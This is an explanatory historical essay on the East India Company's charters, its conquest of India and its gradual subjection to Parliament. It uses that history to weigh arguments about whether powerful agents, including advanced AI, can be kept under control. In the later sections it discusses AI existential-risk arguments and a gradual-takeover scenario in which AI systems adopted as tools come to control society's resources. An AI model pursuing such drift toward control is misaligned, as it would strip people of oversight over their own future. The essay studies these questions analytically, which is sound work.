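# The East India Company: How a Corporation Conquered India, and Whether It Was Ever Under Control

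## What the East India Company was, and the claim it is used to test

The East India Company was an English trading corporation that became the ruler of most of India. Queen Elizabeth I chartered it on 31 December 1600 to bring spices and other goods from Asia. Parliament took the government of India away from it in 1858 and dissolved it on 1 June 1874. In between, the Company acquired forts, law courts, mints, a navy and an army. In 1647 it had 23 trading posts and 90 employees in India, according to AM Digital's *Thematic Areas*, a guide to the Company's archive. At the time of the 1857 uprising it had over 230,000 Indian soldiers on its payroll, according to Cartwright's *East India Company* (2022).

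### Shareholders, directors and the men in India

Elizabeth's grant turned the Earl of Cumberland and 215 knights, aldermen and merchants into a single legal person, which could own property, use its own seal and continue after its members died. At first the members shared rules and privileges but not much money. For the first twelve years, each subscriber paid towards a particular voyage and took his profit from it, according to *The Government of India* (Ilbert, 1922), a survey of the charters and Acts by a lawyer who had served on the Governor-General's council. After 1612 the subscribers pooled their money in a "joint stock", though for decades the Company ran several such pools side by side. A charter from Oliver Cromwell in 1657 merged them into one. An investor now owned a share of the whole enterprise and could get his money back by selling that share to someone else. Because the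 capital stayed in the Company, it could pay for forts, warehouses and garrisons that no single voyage would have justified.

Two assemblies in London governed the Company, and neither represented the people it came to rule. Both were called "courts", meaning meetings rather than tribunals. Under the first charter, members elected a governor and 24 "committees" each year (a "committee" was one man). The committees were the forerunners of the Court of Directors, the board of 24 that ran the Company in the eighteenth century. The shareholders met as the Court of Proprietors, which elected the directors and could overrule them until 1784. Charles II's charter of 1661 gave members one vote for every £500 of stock. By the eighteenth century, Cartwright writes, the proprietors included nobles, politicians, merchants, widows and foreigners.

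At first, the shareholders chiefly owned a monopoly on all English trade between the Cape of Good Hope and the Straits of Magellan, an area that took in the Indian and Pacific oceans and their coasts. An Englishman who traded there without the Company's licence forfeited his ship and cargo, half to the Queen and half to the Company. He then stayed in prison until he gave a £1,000 bond not to do it again, according to the abstract of the charter on British History Online. The monopoly did not bind foreigners, and Roos, writing for History.com, notes the stiff competition from the Portuguese, Spanish and Dutch.

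Ilbert thought the monopoly reasonable for its time. He argued that trade competition outside Europe meant war, and that only a strong association could negotiate with Asian princes, discipline its own agents and drive off European rivals. This is a colonial official's defence of a colonial institution, but it explains why English governments kept adding powers of coercion to a commercial privilege. They also had a financial motive, since the privilege needed renewing and they could charge for renewal. Banglapedia's *Charter Acts* records that the Stuart kings often borrowed from the Company and did not repay, and Ilbert describes later ministers extracting public loans from the Company in return for its rights.

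In Asia the Company worked through trading posts known as "factories", where agents called factors bought and stored goods. Three of them grew into regional governments, the presidencies. Madras began as a fort in 1639, Bombay came to the Company from the Crown in the 1660s, and Calcutta, founded in 1690, became the seat of the Bengal presidency. A governor or president ran each presidency with a council of senior merchants and corresponded directly with London. Until 1773 no presidency had authority over the other two.

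Letters between London and Calcutta went by sailing ship around Africa and commonly took about six months, sometimes much longer. Ships had to wait for the monsoon winds, so a reply to the directors could take well over a year, and two years was not unusual. A governor could start a war, and perhaps finish it, before anyone in London knew he was considering one. By the 1840s, steamships and the overland route across Egypt had cut the journey to about two months or less, but the Company already held most of the territory it would ever conquer.

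### What the charters allowed

Recent writers disagree about whether Elizabeth gave the merchants a right to make war. Cartwright says she did, and so does Lowy Institute's *Original corporate raiders*, a review of William Dalrymple's history *The Anarchy* (2019). Dalrymple writes of "semi-sovereign privileges to rule territories and raise armies" in a passage reprinted in Far Outliers' *Origin of the British East India Company, 1600* (2020), though he adds that the wording was ambiguous and that later officials exploited the ambiguity. The World's *The company and the state* (2022) describes the Company gradually gaining the capacities of a state over the following century.

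The charter supports the gradual version. Its main provisions, as described by Ilbert and the abstract on British History Online, are commercial. The Company received its monopoly for fifteen years. It could export £30,000 in coin or bullion on each voyage and send out six ships and six pinnaces a year with 500 mariners. It could buy land, as corporations ordinarily could. It could also make "reasonable laws" for its own members and employees and enforce them by fine or imprisonment, provided that they did not conflict with the laws of England. Ilbert compares this clause to the by-law powers of any town or trading corporation of the day. Neither account lists any power to wage war, raise troops, build forts or govern a foreign population. An editorial note to the extracts in *Charter of the East India Company* contrasts this with the charter of the Dutch East India Company, founded in 1602,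 which explicitly granted powers of war and diplomacy.

Two other documents support this conclusion. When Charles I chartered the Massachusetts Bay Company in 1628, he gave it power to make laws for its lands and for the people "inhabiting and to inhabit the same", so the Crown could explicitly authorise a colony when it intended to. Until 1615, the East India Company's commanders needed a royal commission for each voyage before they could punish murder or mutiny at sea. The Company could issue these commissions itself from that year, but for offences on land only from 1623. Since it had needed royal permission even to punish mutiny, it is very unlikely to have held a general right to make war.

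The Company's first fleet was armed. Its flagship was a former privateer called the *Scourge of Malice*, which the merchants renamed the *Red Dragon*, and their inventory included 40 muskets, 24 pikes, 13 sakers (a type of cannon) and 25 barrels of powder. But carrying guns for a dangerous voyage did not mean the Company had a sovereign's permission to start a war.

That permission came from Charles II, whose charter of 1661 gave the Company command of its fortresses and the right to build more. It could send out warships, men and ammunition to defend them, and could "continue or make peace or war with any people that are not Christians" in the places where it traded. It could also seize unlicensed English traders and ship them home. The governor and council of each settlement became judges in civil and criminal cases. *Selected Documents on Eighteenth Century Anglo-Indian Legal History*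 quotes the clause, which gave them jurisdiction over everyone belonging to the Company "or that shall live under them", whatever their origin. Banglapedia describes this more narrowly, as jurisdiction over English subjects. The governor and council at Madras did not decide until 1678 that the charter made them a high court, and they then began to sit in the fort's chapel on Wednesdays and Saturdays.

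In a charter that Ilbert dates to 1669, the king granted the Company the port and island of Bombay for a rent of £10 a year, with power to make laws for its inhabitants and to defend it by force. Ilbert sees in these provisions the trading association turning into a territorial sovereign. The charter of 1677 let the Company coin money at Bombay for use in the East Indies but not in England. Coinage was a traditional mark of sovereignty, though it also made it easier to pay for cloth and pepper. In 1683 the Company received full power to declare war and make peace with the "heathen nations" within its limits, to raise and train armies, and to impose martial law in its settlements. In 1686 James II added the right to appoint admirals.

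The charter of 1683 also reserved to the Crown "the sovereign right, powers, and dominion" over the Company's forts and settlements, along with the power to make war or peace itself whenever it chose to intervene. Under the earlier charters, Elizabeth could end hers on two years' notice if the trade did not profit the realm, and James I's renewal of 1609 was perpetual but could be cancelled on three years' notice. English governments therefore created the Company's military powers deliberately, over about twenty-five years, and on paper they never gave up the right to overrule it. The question for the later history is whether they could use that right, and when they did.

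### The Mughal empire

The king of England could not grant the Company rights over land he did not hold, so in India it began by asking local rulers for permission to trade. The Mughals, a Muslim dynasty of Central Asian descent, had ruled in northern India since 1526 and by 1700 claimed nearly the whole subcontinent. In each province a governor, or nawab, commanded the troops and kept order, while a separate official, the diwan, collected the revenue, so that nobody controlled both the army and the money. This arrangement decayed after the emperor Aurangzeb died in 1707. The rulers of Bengal and other rich provinces combined the two offices, kept more of the revenue and passed their posts to their heirs, while still professing loyalty to the emperor. Elsewhere the Marathas, a confederacy from western India, conquered Mughal territory outright. The Company had already fought the empire once,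 while it was still strong. History Today's *Aurangzeb versus the East India Company* recounts how Sir Josiah Child, the financier who led the Company in the 1680s, adopted a policy of armed force and went to war with the Mughals. He lost, and the Company went back to trading by the emperor's permission. The provincial rulers it fought later had far fewer resources than the empire had had.

### Chronology

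Most of these dates come from Ilbert's survey and the chronology in Robins's *The Corporation That Changed the World* (2012), a history of the Company as a business.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1600 | Elizabeth I charters the Company with a fifteen-year monopoly |
| 1602 | Dutch merchants form their own, better-funded East India Company |
| 1612 | The Company sets up a factory at Surat, in western India |
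| 1623 | Dutch forces execute Company merchants at Amboyna, in present-day Indonesia; the Company turns towards India |
| 1639 | The Company establishes Fort St George at Madras |
| 1657 | Cromwell's charter creates a permanent joint stock |
| 1661 | Charles II grants powers of war, peace and justice |
| 1668–69 | The Crown transfers Bombay to the Company |
| 1686–89 | The Company fights the Mughal empire and loses |
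| 1690 | The Company founds its base at Calcutta |
| 1695 | Parliament investigates Company corruption for the first time |
| 1698 | Parliament awards the Asian trade to a rival company |
| 1709 | The two companies complete their merger |
| 1717 | The Mughal emperor grants wide trading privileges |
| 1757 | Company troops under Robert Clive defeat the Nawab of Bengal at Plassey |
| 1764 | The Company defeats a Mughal-led alliance at Buxar |
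| 1765 | The emperor grants the diwani, the right to collect revenue in Bengal, Bihar and Orissa |
| 1770 | Famine in Bengal kills between one and ten million people |
| 1772–73 | The Company asks the government for financial help; Parliament passes the Regulating Act |
| 1784 | Pitt's India Act sets up the Board of Control, a body of ministers, to supervise the Company |
| 1813 | Parliament ends the monopoly of trade with India |
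| 1833 | Parliament ends the Company's trading but leaves it governing India |
| 1853 | Parliament opens the Company's civil service to competitive examination |
| 1857 | Indian soldiers mutiny and a wide uprising follows |
| 1858 | The Crown takes over the government of India |
| 1874 | Parliament dissolves the Company |

### The claim under test

People cite this history both for and against the claim that humanity has reliably constrained powerful collective agents. A collective agent is an organisation, such as a corporation or a state, that pursues goals and can do things no individual member could. The Company conquered Bengal, which no director could have done alone and few of the shareholders of 1600 can have imagined wanting to do.

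The claim matters to a common argument for alarm about artificial intelligence, which holds that if people build systems far more capable than any human, and those systems pursue aims that differ from ours, we should expect to lose control of them. Katja Grace, an AI researcher, has replied that corporations already fit much of that description and that people live with them. The Company is a hard test for her reply because it had an army and a tax base as well as a business. Allison Stanger, a faculty associate at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, takes the same history as a warning. According to a 2025 notice from the center, she argues that technology firms, and AI companies in particular, are repeating past colonisation at a faster pace. She likens the Company's gradual colonisation of India to the rapid spread of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, through American public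 life. Without prompt action, Stanger writes, democracies risk "permanent subordination to unelected digital sovereigns". She is comparing the Company with the firms that build AI, whereas Grace compares corporations with the AI systems themselves.

The word "reliably" makes this a claim about a base rate, which is how often an outcome has occurred in a class of past cases, used to estimate the next case. If twenty trading companies had acquired armies and states had brought nineteen of them under control, someone asked about a twenty-first could start from 95 per cent and adjust for whatever was different about it. One company cannot supply a rate, but it can show the difficulty of deciding what counts as a success, which has to be settled before any counting. Some events in the Company's history look like constraint under one meaning of the word and like failure under another, and there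 are at least four meanings to consider.

The weakest version of the claim is *eventual authority*, that some government gained effective command of the organisation in the end. It sets no deadline and does not depend on what happened before then. For the Company, the possible dates run from 1773 to 1858. A legal right to command is not enough, because the Crown had the right to overrule the Company all along, and by that standard the Company would have been under control on the day it won Plassey.

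A more demanding reading is *control before grave harm*, which depends on the order of events. The Bengal famine came in 1770, five years after the Company took over the province's revenue and three years before the Regulating Act, the first major Act to reform the Company's government. How much the Company caused the famine is disputed, but to the extent that it did, the Act came too late to meet this standard. Anyone who fears an irreversible catastrophe from AI will care far more about this reading than about eventual authority, since eventual authority is no help if the damage removes the government's chance to act.

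Another standard is *protection of the governed*, meaning who benefited from restraining the Company. A state can take control of a company and go on taxing the same villages for itself. Command passed from the directors in Leadenhall Street to ministers in Westminster, both groups in London, and by this standard the change counts only as far as it improved the lives of the Company's subjects in India. The corresponding worry about AI is a system that reliably obeys its owners but harms everyone else.

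Last, *restraint by standing institutions* requires control to come from laws, courts, inspections and scheduled reviews that operate in ordinary years, not from a crisis or luck. The Company's record looks mixed. The Regulating Act of 1773 followed an appeal for a bailout, and the Crown's takeover in 1858 followed a rebellion. Yet Ilbert points out that the main Acts between 1773 and 1853, except Pitt's Act of 1784, came at regular intervals of twenty years. The Company's privileges ran for fixed terms, and Parliament had to decide what to renew when each term expired. On those occasions it ended the Company's monopoly of Indian trade in 1813 and the rest of its commerce in 1833.

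## The case that the Company was brought under control

The hopeful reading of the Company's history starts from an argument about corporations in general. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) set out what she took to be the standard argument that advanced AI will probably end in existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something as final. One of her objections is that the argument "proves too much about corporations", which she illustrated by rewriting it with "corporation" in place of "AI".

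### Grace's substitution

The original has three premises. AI systems more capable than any human are likely to be goal-directed, meaning they push the world towards particular outcomes. Those outcomes will probably be about as bad, from a human point of view, as an empty universe. And systems with such goals, in the numbers likely to exist, could take control of the future from humans.

The first premise becomes that any given corporation is likely to be goal-directed, because goal-directed behaviour is valuable. In the original argument, Grace adds that machine learning may produce goal-directed systems by accident, which has no obvious counterpart in company law. She concedes that a couple of parts don't apply to corporations, but she doesn't think the argument needs them.

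The second becomes the claim that a corporation's goals will probably be disastrous. Nobody knows how to specify human values fully or instil a chosen goal reliably, and most goals give whoever holds them a reason to gather money and power that other people also want. Grace's example in the AI version is a system told only to "maximize company revenue", which earns well for a time and then uses its influence to pursue revenue at society's expense. Replacing the AI with a corporation barely changes the example.

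The third claim becomes that corporations with bad goals could take control of the future, either quickly, through superior technology and strategy, or gradually, by accumulating resources. The gradual route is the plausible one here, since a large corporation has far more labour, money and information than any single person.

It should follow that corporations will very likely ruin the future, but hardly anyone believes this. Grace grants that there are real problems with corporations of the kind the argument describes, but people do not generally consider them "existentially deadly". She anticipates the replies that corporations consist of humans who can rein them in, or that they are not clever or coherent enough to be dangerous. If one of those facts protects us, she answers, then anyone making the argument about AI has to include it and show that AI is different. She still thinks existential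 risk from AI is a reasonable concern, and doubts only that anyone could show it to be overwhelmingly likely.

She then describes what the world would look like if her objection were sound, and her description closely resembles the present world. Corporations seek power, and their goals differ from human goals but overlap with them enough that many people are glad corporations exist. They cause problems that people and organised groups can keep under control, "for some definition of 'under control'". Grace does not say which definition she means, though much depends on it. It could mean that someone eventually gains authority over the corporation, that control comes before grave harm, that the people it governs are protected, or that standing institutions restrain it.

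She also does not discuss the East India Company, the hardest test her argument could face. The simplest explanation of why people can live with corporations is that states have soldiers and corporations do not. If a supermarket chain defies a court, the police can close its shops. But the Company had its own soldiers and courts. In a New York Times essay of August 2026, reprinted by the Indian newspaper DT Next, the historian William Dalrymple puts its army in 1803 at some 200,000 men, about twice the size of the standing British Army. By his figures, its annual spending in Britain was about a quarter of the government's, and in the 1820s it controlled around three-quarters of the shipping tonnage between Europe and Asia. Dalrymple told Time that when he proposed his history of the Company in 2013, he wrote that it had no modern equivalent.

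If Parliament brought even this corporation under control, Grace's observation does not depend on corporations being weak. But if Parliament failed, the corporate version of the argument sounds less absurd than she needs it to, because one corporation did take control of the future of a very large number of people.

### Dalrymple's verdict

Dalrymple's essay *What It Took to Dismantle the Most Powerful Company in the World* is mostly a warning about American technology firms, but it ends by declaring that "States can master corporations" and citing the taming of the Company as proof. He was gloomier in his earlier book *The Anarchy*, where he called the Company "history's most ominous warning" about the abuse of corporate power, in a line that the Lowy Institute review quotes. But in a passage that History News Network reproduces from the book, he also allows that states can regulate corporations,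 adding that a corporation "will use all the resources in its power to resist".

Dalrymple's account of how the Company was brought under control begins in February 1788, when the House of Lords began the trial of Warren Hastings, who had governed much of India for the Company. Edmund Burke, the politician and philosopher, led the prosecution for seven years and lost. Dalrymple quotes Edward Thurlow, who presided, as remarking that corporations have "neither bodies to be punished nor souls to be condemned". The trial left the Company itself intact, and Dalrymple credits legislation with bringing it under control. In his account, the decisive law came only in 1858, after the previous year's uprising had alarmed the British government into taking over the Company's territories and army.

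Dalrymple finds the same capacity in governments now. In October 2020 Jack Ma, a founder of the Chinese technology firm Alibaba, publicly mocked China's financial regulators. Within days the stock-market flotation of his finance company, Ant Group, was called off, and Alibaba was later fined $2.75 billion. In the winter of 2025–26 the AI company Anthropic refused a Pentagon demand to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes, because it would not permit mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told every federal agency to stop using them. Dalrymple notes that this second example is awkward, because the government punished a company for restraining itself. Both cases show that a determined government can hurt a rich firm, but neither firm had an army, so the Company is still his only evidence about armed corporations.

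He heavily qualifies that evidence. Getting the Company back under control took 85 years, three interventions by Parliament, a famine, a bankruptcy and the bloodiest colonial uprising of the century, and "by then, the damage in India was done". British exploitation of India continued afterwards much as before. He thinks that once a company has taken on the functions of a state, the chance to reverse the change soon passes. He also thinks governments still have the instruments to control companies but lack the nerve to use them.

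The 85 years run from the Regulating Act of 1773 to 1858. This understates the delay, because the famine and the bankruptcy both came before 1773. The delay was 93 years if counted from 1765, when the Company took over Bengal's revenue.

Dalrymple also makes his own conclusion harder to defend by describing the Company as answerable only to its shareholders and entitled by its first charter to wage war. The Crown granted that power only in 1661, and later reserved the right to overrule the Company's use of it. The best argument for control therefore begins earlier than Dalrymple's, with the terms on which the Company held its powers.

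### Dependence on the charter

For most of its first century and a half, the Company was vulnerable to whoever governed England. *The East Indian Monopoly and the Transition from Limited Access in England* (Bogart 2017) links the security of its monopoly to its political connections, the stability of the government and how badly that government needed money. James I licensed a rival voyage in 1604, four years after Elizabeth had promised the Company the whole trade. In 1617 he chartered a competing company under the Scottish seal, and the English merchants had to buy it out. Charles I backed another group of rivals in 1635 and took £10,000 of stock in their venture. In 1641, desperate for money, he made the Company lend him its entire stock of pepper, worth £63,283, and about half of the loan was never repaid.

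Parliament could treat the Company just as roughly. When William III needed loans for his war with France, the Company offered £500,000. A rival syndicate offered £2 million, and Parliament gave it the Asian trade in 1698. The older Company survived by putting £315,000 into its rival's loan, which entitled it to keep trading, and then arranging a merger. More than a century later, in a petition that Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, prints under February 1813, the Company explained that its "corporate capacity and privileges" would have been extinguished but for provisions that Parliament chose to make. *Parting Companies*, a scholarly article, presents the merger and the Company's loans to the government as signs of its "willing subordination to the interest of the British state".

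Bogart's account also counts against the view that the charter restrained the Company. Early kings used their power over the Company arbitrarily, but as British politics became more stable, the government intervened less often and more lawfully. In 1744 the Company lent the government £1 million at 3 per cent, and in return Parliament guaranteed its monopoly until at least 1780. Ministers kept that promise, so when the Company defeated the Nawab of Bengal in 1757 and took over his province's revenue in 1765, its trading privileges were not due for renewal for years. When the term ran out, the prime minister, Lord North, first asked for a loan of £2 million, came down to £1.4 million, threatened to end the charter, and in 1781 settled for a payment of £400,000, which the Company did not pay in full. Britain was fighting the French at the time and needed the Company's army in India.

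The government had regained its leverage over the Company by 1813. Britain had other sources of revenue, and manufacturers in Manchester and Liverpool wanted to sell to India. Parliament received 130 petitions for opening the trade, and the Company lost its Indian monopoly. "I had no idea we stood on such weak ground", one director said. The weakness was partly bad luck, since an assassin had killed the prime minister, Spencer Perceval, in May 1812, and the election that followed left the Company with far fewer friends on the government's side. Bogart also partly attributes the loss to the growth of northern industry and the falling value of Indian customs duties, so the murder probably affected how badly the Company lost more than whether it would eventually lose.

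After that, the charter renewals of 1793, 1813, 1833 and 1853 "successively whittled away" the Company's commercial rights, according to UK Parliament's *East India Company and Raj 1785-1858*. The 1813 Act also asserted the Crown's sovereignty over all the Company's territories, and the 1833 Act gave the ministers on the Board of Control full authority over the Company. Prinsep, a former member of the governing council in India, wrote in his pamphlet *The India Question in 1853* that a leading feature of the system was the Company's duty to give Parliament and the country a full account of its trust every twenty years. In the Commons debate of 12 February 1858, recorded in Hansard, a speaker described the Company after 1833 as "but a phantom of its original body".

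The last renewal, in 1853, had no fixed term. According to the preamble of UK Parliament's *An Act for the better Government of India*, the 1858 statute that ended the Company's rule, the Company held its territories in trust for the Queen only "until Parliament should otherwise provide". In law, the directors were managing the territories on the Queen's behalf, and Parliament could end that role in any session.

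### How the Company went

In the winter of 1857–58, the government announced that it would take over governing India from the Company, and the Company responded with a petition. The philosopher John Stuart Mill, a senior official at the Company's London headquarters, drafted it, according to The Victorian Web. Sixteen of the eighteen directors approved it, and according to an account given to the Lords and recorded in Hansard, only four shareholders dissented.

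Thomas Baring presented the Company's petition to the Commons on 9 February 1858. According to his summary in Hansard, the Company asked for an inquiry into the mutiny and for no change while the fighting lasted. It argued that ministers had held "a deciding voice" in Indian government for decades, so abolishing the Company would punish the junior partner and promote the one with the larger share in any mistakes. It also reminded the House that it had "always willingly acquiesced" when Parliament reduced its powers before. "Willingly" is generous, given how hard the Company had fought in 1813, but it had acquiesced. In July, with the Bill before the Lords, the Company asked permission to send a lawyer to speak against it. Lord Shaftesbury disagreed with the request but presented it anyway, saying in Hansard that so great a body should be able to record its "final and solemn appeal".

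The Act became law on 2 August. A single clause transferred the Company's armed forces to the Queen, on the same pay and terms of service. The Act also allowed the directors to elect seven of the fifteen members of the new Council of India. If they refused, the Crown would choose those seven. The Company remained a legal entity until Parliament dissolved it in 1874. It never turned its army on the British state while it was losing its powers.

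By 1858 the Company had little reason or means to resist the British government. Its shareholders kept their dividend, which was charged to the revenues of India. Its directors lived in London, within reach of the courts, and much of the Bengal army had just mutinied. A sceptic can cite these facts to play down the Company's compliance, but they support the case that it was under control. Controlling an organisation usually means making its leaders better off if they comply, and seldom means defeating it in battle. By 1858 Britain had put the leaders of the Company, which had once commanded more soldiers than the king, in that position.

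### What the reading has to show

The Company's peaceful end is solid evidence that the government eventually had authority over it. A stronger claim requires cases in which the government overruled the Company. The rival company of 1698, the loss of the monopoly in 1813 and the abolition of 1858 all qualify, but the first two concerned who could trade with Asia, and none of the three stopped the Company from conquering anyone. The case would be much stronger with an example of a war that the Company did not fight because ministers forbade it.

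Anyone who argues that the Company was brought under control also has to say when. If the date is 1858, control came after the conquest was complete. Choosing 1784, when supervision began, makes the case look better, and the Company's own petition supports that date, though the Company had an obvious interest in sharing the blame. But governors-general kept adding territory up to the annexation of Oudh, in northern India, in 1856. If ministers controlled the Company throughout that period, they also controlled its expansion, and their control did not restrain what the Company did in India.

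Grace's argument needs only a weaker claim than this, that corporations have not caused an existential catastrophe, and a century of harm in Bengal does not refute it. Anyone who goes further and cites the Company as grounds for confidence about AI has to show that Parliament would have brought the Company under control without the particular crises that forced it to act, and that an 85-year delay would be acceptable with AI.

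## The case that control failed

The pessimistic reading of the Company's history is older than the hopeful one. On 1 December 1783 the House of Commons debated a bill, proposed by Charles James Fox, then a leading minister, to transfer the government of India from the Company's directors to seven commissioners named by Parliament. Burke, who had spent years on the committees that investigated the Company, defended the bill in *Mr. Burke's Speech, On the 1st December 1783*. He argued that a trading company had become a government, that the thirty million people under it could not restrain it, and that its money was corrupting Parliament, which had the power to do so.

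### Burke's diagnosis

Fox's opponents called the bill an attack on "the chartered rights of men". Burke answered that Magna Carta was a charter to restrain power and destroy monopoly, whereas the Company's charter established a monopoly and created power. He admitted the Company held its rights lawfully and had paid for them several times over. But he thought anyone with political power over people held it in trust for those people's benefit, and that a trustee had to answer to whoever had granted the trust. Parliament, he argued, had sold the Company "our authority, not our controul", and could take that authority back if the Company abused it.

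Burke set himself four conditions before he would interfere with the charter. The matter had to be important, the abuse had to be great, it had to be habitual, and the Company had to be unable to correct it. The first was easy to meet, since by his figures the Company ruled 281,412 square miles and more than four times the population of Great Britain. To show that the abuse was great and habitual, he made sweeping claims, including that the Company had broken every treaty it had made and ruined every Indian ruler who had trusted it.

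Edmund Burke's explanation of why the abuse did not correct itself is more useful today than his list of crimes. He said that earlier conquerors of India had shed more blood, but they had stayed. If they ruined the country, they and their children had to live in it, so they soon had reasons to stop. The Company's men were "boys almost", who came out to make a fortune quickly and took it home to England. Burke said "the cries of India are given to seas and winds", because by then these men were beyond the reach of any harm they had done to Bengal.

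By 1783, Burke argued, shareholders who lived on their dividends no longer controlled the Company. Such shareholders would have cared little for Indians, he thought, but they would have intervened to protect their own trade, since employees who plundered Bengal were also robbing the Company. The stock that qualified a man to be a director cost about £2,500 and paid him about £160 a year, while a director's son newly arrived in Bengal might sell a single contract for £40,000. People therefore bought stock for its vote, which they used to protect friends and patrons in India. On this account, the employees chose the directors, and the head office in Leadenhall Street was a meeting place for the employees' agents.

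Burke cited a recent example of the shareholders defying the Commons. In 1782 the Commons resolved that the directors ought to recall Warren Hastings, the governor-general, and William Hornby, the governor of Bombay. The shareholders met and told the directors not to. The directors held their own inquiry from June to October and decided to remove both men anyway, though seven directors protested. The shareholders then met again and ordered them to rescind the decision. Burke said they did this without looking at a single paper. Hastings kept his post, and Burke told the House that "the representatives of the people of Great Britain are defeated".

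He was just as worried about the House. Men came back from India rich and often under suspicion, and they needed friends in power. "They marry into your families; they enter into your senate", he told members. They also lent money to landowners and found jobs for members' relations. A minister who shielded such a man gained the use of his fortune and might be corrupted by it. Anyone who tried to reform the Company would offend people able to take revenge, in order to help people "who cannot so much as give you thanks".

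MPs also had trouble understanding the Company they were supposed to supervise. In a 1783 report drafted for a Commons committee, which appears in *The Works of the Right Honourable Edmund Burke, Vol. VIII*, Burke complained that the technical language of the Company's records left members "fatigued into such a despair" of ever knowing enough about India. The records were also becoming less informative. From 1772 the Company had governed Bengal's districts through provincial councils, whose members had to record their reasons and disagreements, so a diligent reader in London could form some idea of what was happening. In 1781, Burke said, Hastings abolished the councils without the directors' consent and put a committee in Calcutta in charge of the revenue. Under its instructions, the committee's members did not have to record dissents, and accounts that had once filled volumes now fitted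 on one sheet of paper.

### How far to trust Burke

Burke was speaking for his own party's bill. Its opponents pointed out that Fox would fill the new commission with his friends, who would then control appointments in India. Burke replied, more or less, that a minister has to appoint somebody. He had also changed his mind since opposing the Regulating Act ten years earlier as a violation of the Company's charter. He acknowledged in the speech that the committees' reports owed much to Philip Francis, who had been Hastings's bitterest opponent on the Calcutta council and had fought a duel with him. Burke later prosecuted Hastings, and his claim about every treaty and every prince already reads like a prosecutor's.

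The quarrel over the recall doesn't depend on any of this, because it took place publicly in London. It is good evidence that the Company would defy the House of Commons, but much weaker evidence that Parliament could not control the Company, because the Commons had passed only a resolution, which did not have the force of law. Fox's bill would have had that force, but after it passed the Commons, the Lords rejected it because George III had let it be known that he would regard anyone who voted for it as his enemy.

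Burke had some hope for what Parliament could do, but he thought it hopeless to leave the Company to reform itself under supervision. He compared the rival plan, which would keep the directors and put a minister over them, to appointing the wolf as guardian of the sheep and fitting it with "a curious muzzle". He predicted that either the directors would become mere clerks or the minister would leave everything to them, and that if both tried to govern, they would cause delay and confusion. Parliament adopted a similar plan the following year, in Pitt's India Act.

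Burke wanted Britain to govern India justly, not to leave it. Early in the speech he said that if Britain could not govern India well without corrupting its own constitution, the two would have a reason to separate for ever, but he didn't believe things had come to that. He conceded that the difficulties of governing so distant a people were no argument for the attempt, "but there we are", and Britain had to do the best it could. By contrast, later writers who cite the Company as a case of failed control often mean that the conquest should have been prevented or undone.

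### Drift without a coup

Some people who fear artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, cite the Company among many historical warnings. Others include Cortés in Mexico and Pizarro in Peru, where a small force took over a much larger society by seizing a few points of command. The Company gained power more slowly. It began with a narrow commercial aim, and through victories, alliances, subsidies and tax rights it acquired an army, a revenue and a legal system, long before Britain formally ruled India. No single event transferred power over the subcontinent. Those who draw the parallel suggest that something similar could happen with AI systems that people bring in as tools to run logistics, trade or finance. If those systems come to manage the information, resources and enforcement that a society depends on, control over its future could pass to whatever aims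 the systems actually pursue, without anything that looks like a seizure of power.

Burke described how the Company would prop up an unpopular Indian prince with its own troops, and how the Resident, a British official at the prince's court, would take over part of his revenue to pay for them. When the payments fell behind and became debts, the Resident took over more revenue to cover them. Eventually the prince had neither income nor power, though he was still formally the ruler.

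The drift reading describes this well but fits other parts of the history badly. The Company won its position in Bengal in battle, at Plassey and Buxar. It had also tried force against the Mughals in the 1680s and lost, so it was not the more capable side from the start. Burke's Company is also a poor example of a narrow commercial goal pursued too well. He offered to overlook its crimes as a ruler if anyone could show that it had acted prudently as a merchant, then listed its commercial failures. It did not check prices or demand receipts, and it was borrowing from its own employees to buy its cargoes. The danger he described came from an organisation that had lost control of its own members, not from a machine that pursues its objective relentlessly. A list of takeovers also shows only that they can happen, not how often, because it leaves out the organisations that never tried or were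 stopped.

Allison Stanger also describes a drift in *The AI Raj*, her comparison of the Company with AI firms, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published in September 2025. According to extracts on the blog (Roughly) Daily, the Company's charter limited it to trading posts, negotiation and the defence of commerce, but it came to collect taxes from some 20 million people. She writes that the change was so gradual that few contemporaries noticed sovereignty moving from local rulers to a corporation. She sees the same process in DOGE, which started with access to federal payment systems to find waste and within weeks could reportedly alter government databases. She argues that "each efficiency gain becomes justification for the next transfer of authority".

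In a passage reproduced in The Jackpot's *The AI Raj*, Stanger adds that a congressional inquiry takes months or years, while a firm can change its software overnight, so legislators end up examining "yesterday's problems with yesterday's tools". The comparison is strongest here, because London was always months behind Calcutta, and Burke's committees spent years establishing what Hastings had already done.

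The claims about gradualness and efficiency are weaker. The Company's powers came from open royal grants, and it is hard to find anyone arguing in 1683 that it should have an army because it would run one more efficiently than the state. Contemporaries also noticed the Company's growing power, at least by the time it was ruling Bengal. Burke, then about 54, was astonished by the speed of the change. He asked the Commons who could have believed, when he was born, that they would one day be discussing how British subjects had disposed of the Mughal emperor.

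Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, restates the parallel and draws a conclusion closer to Burke's. She complains that people who depend on AI firms have "no exit and no voice" because they cannot take their history with one firm's system to a competitor and have no say in its rules. She also argues that a company which creates its own overseer decides what that overseer may review. Facebook set up an Oversight Board in 2020 to rule on its content decisions, but in January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg dropped fact-checking and rewrote the platform's speech rules without consulting the board. Burke had a similar objection to letting the Company's directors reform India, since the shareholders who had protected Hastings would elect them.

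### The argument in steps

Put together, these writers supply an argument with four steps:

1. The people the Company conquered could not stop it.
2. Parliament could have stopped it but had little reason to.
3. Parliament acted when the Company threatened British interests.
4. By then Britain kept the conquest and did not reverse it.

Evidence can mostly settle whether the first step is true, and the answer depends on the date. Indians had no vote in Parliament and no practical way into the Court of Proprietors, but in 1783 some of them still had armies. The Marathas had forced a Company army to surrender in 1779, and the Company gave back most of its gains when it made peace with them. Burke observed that the Indian states still secure were those that had never trusted the Company. After the Company defeated Mysore in 1799 and the Marathas in 1818, the first step is close to true. Even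 the great uprising of 1857, which ended the Company's rule, did not end Britain's.

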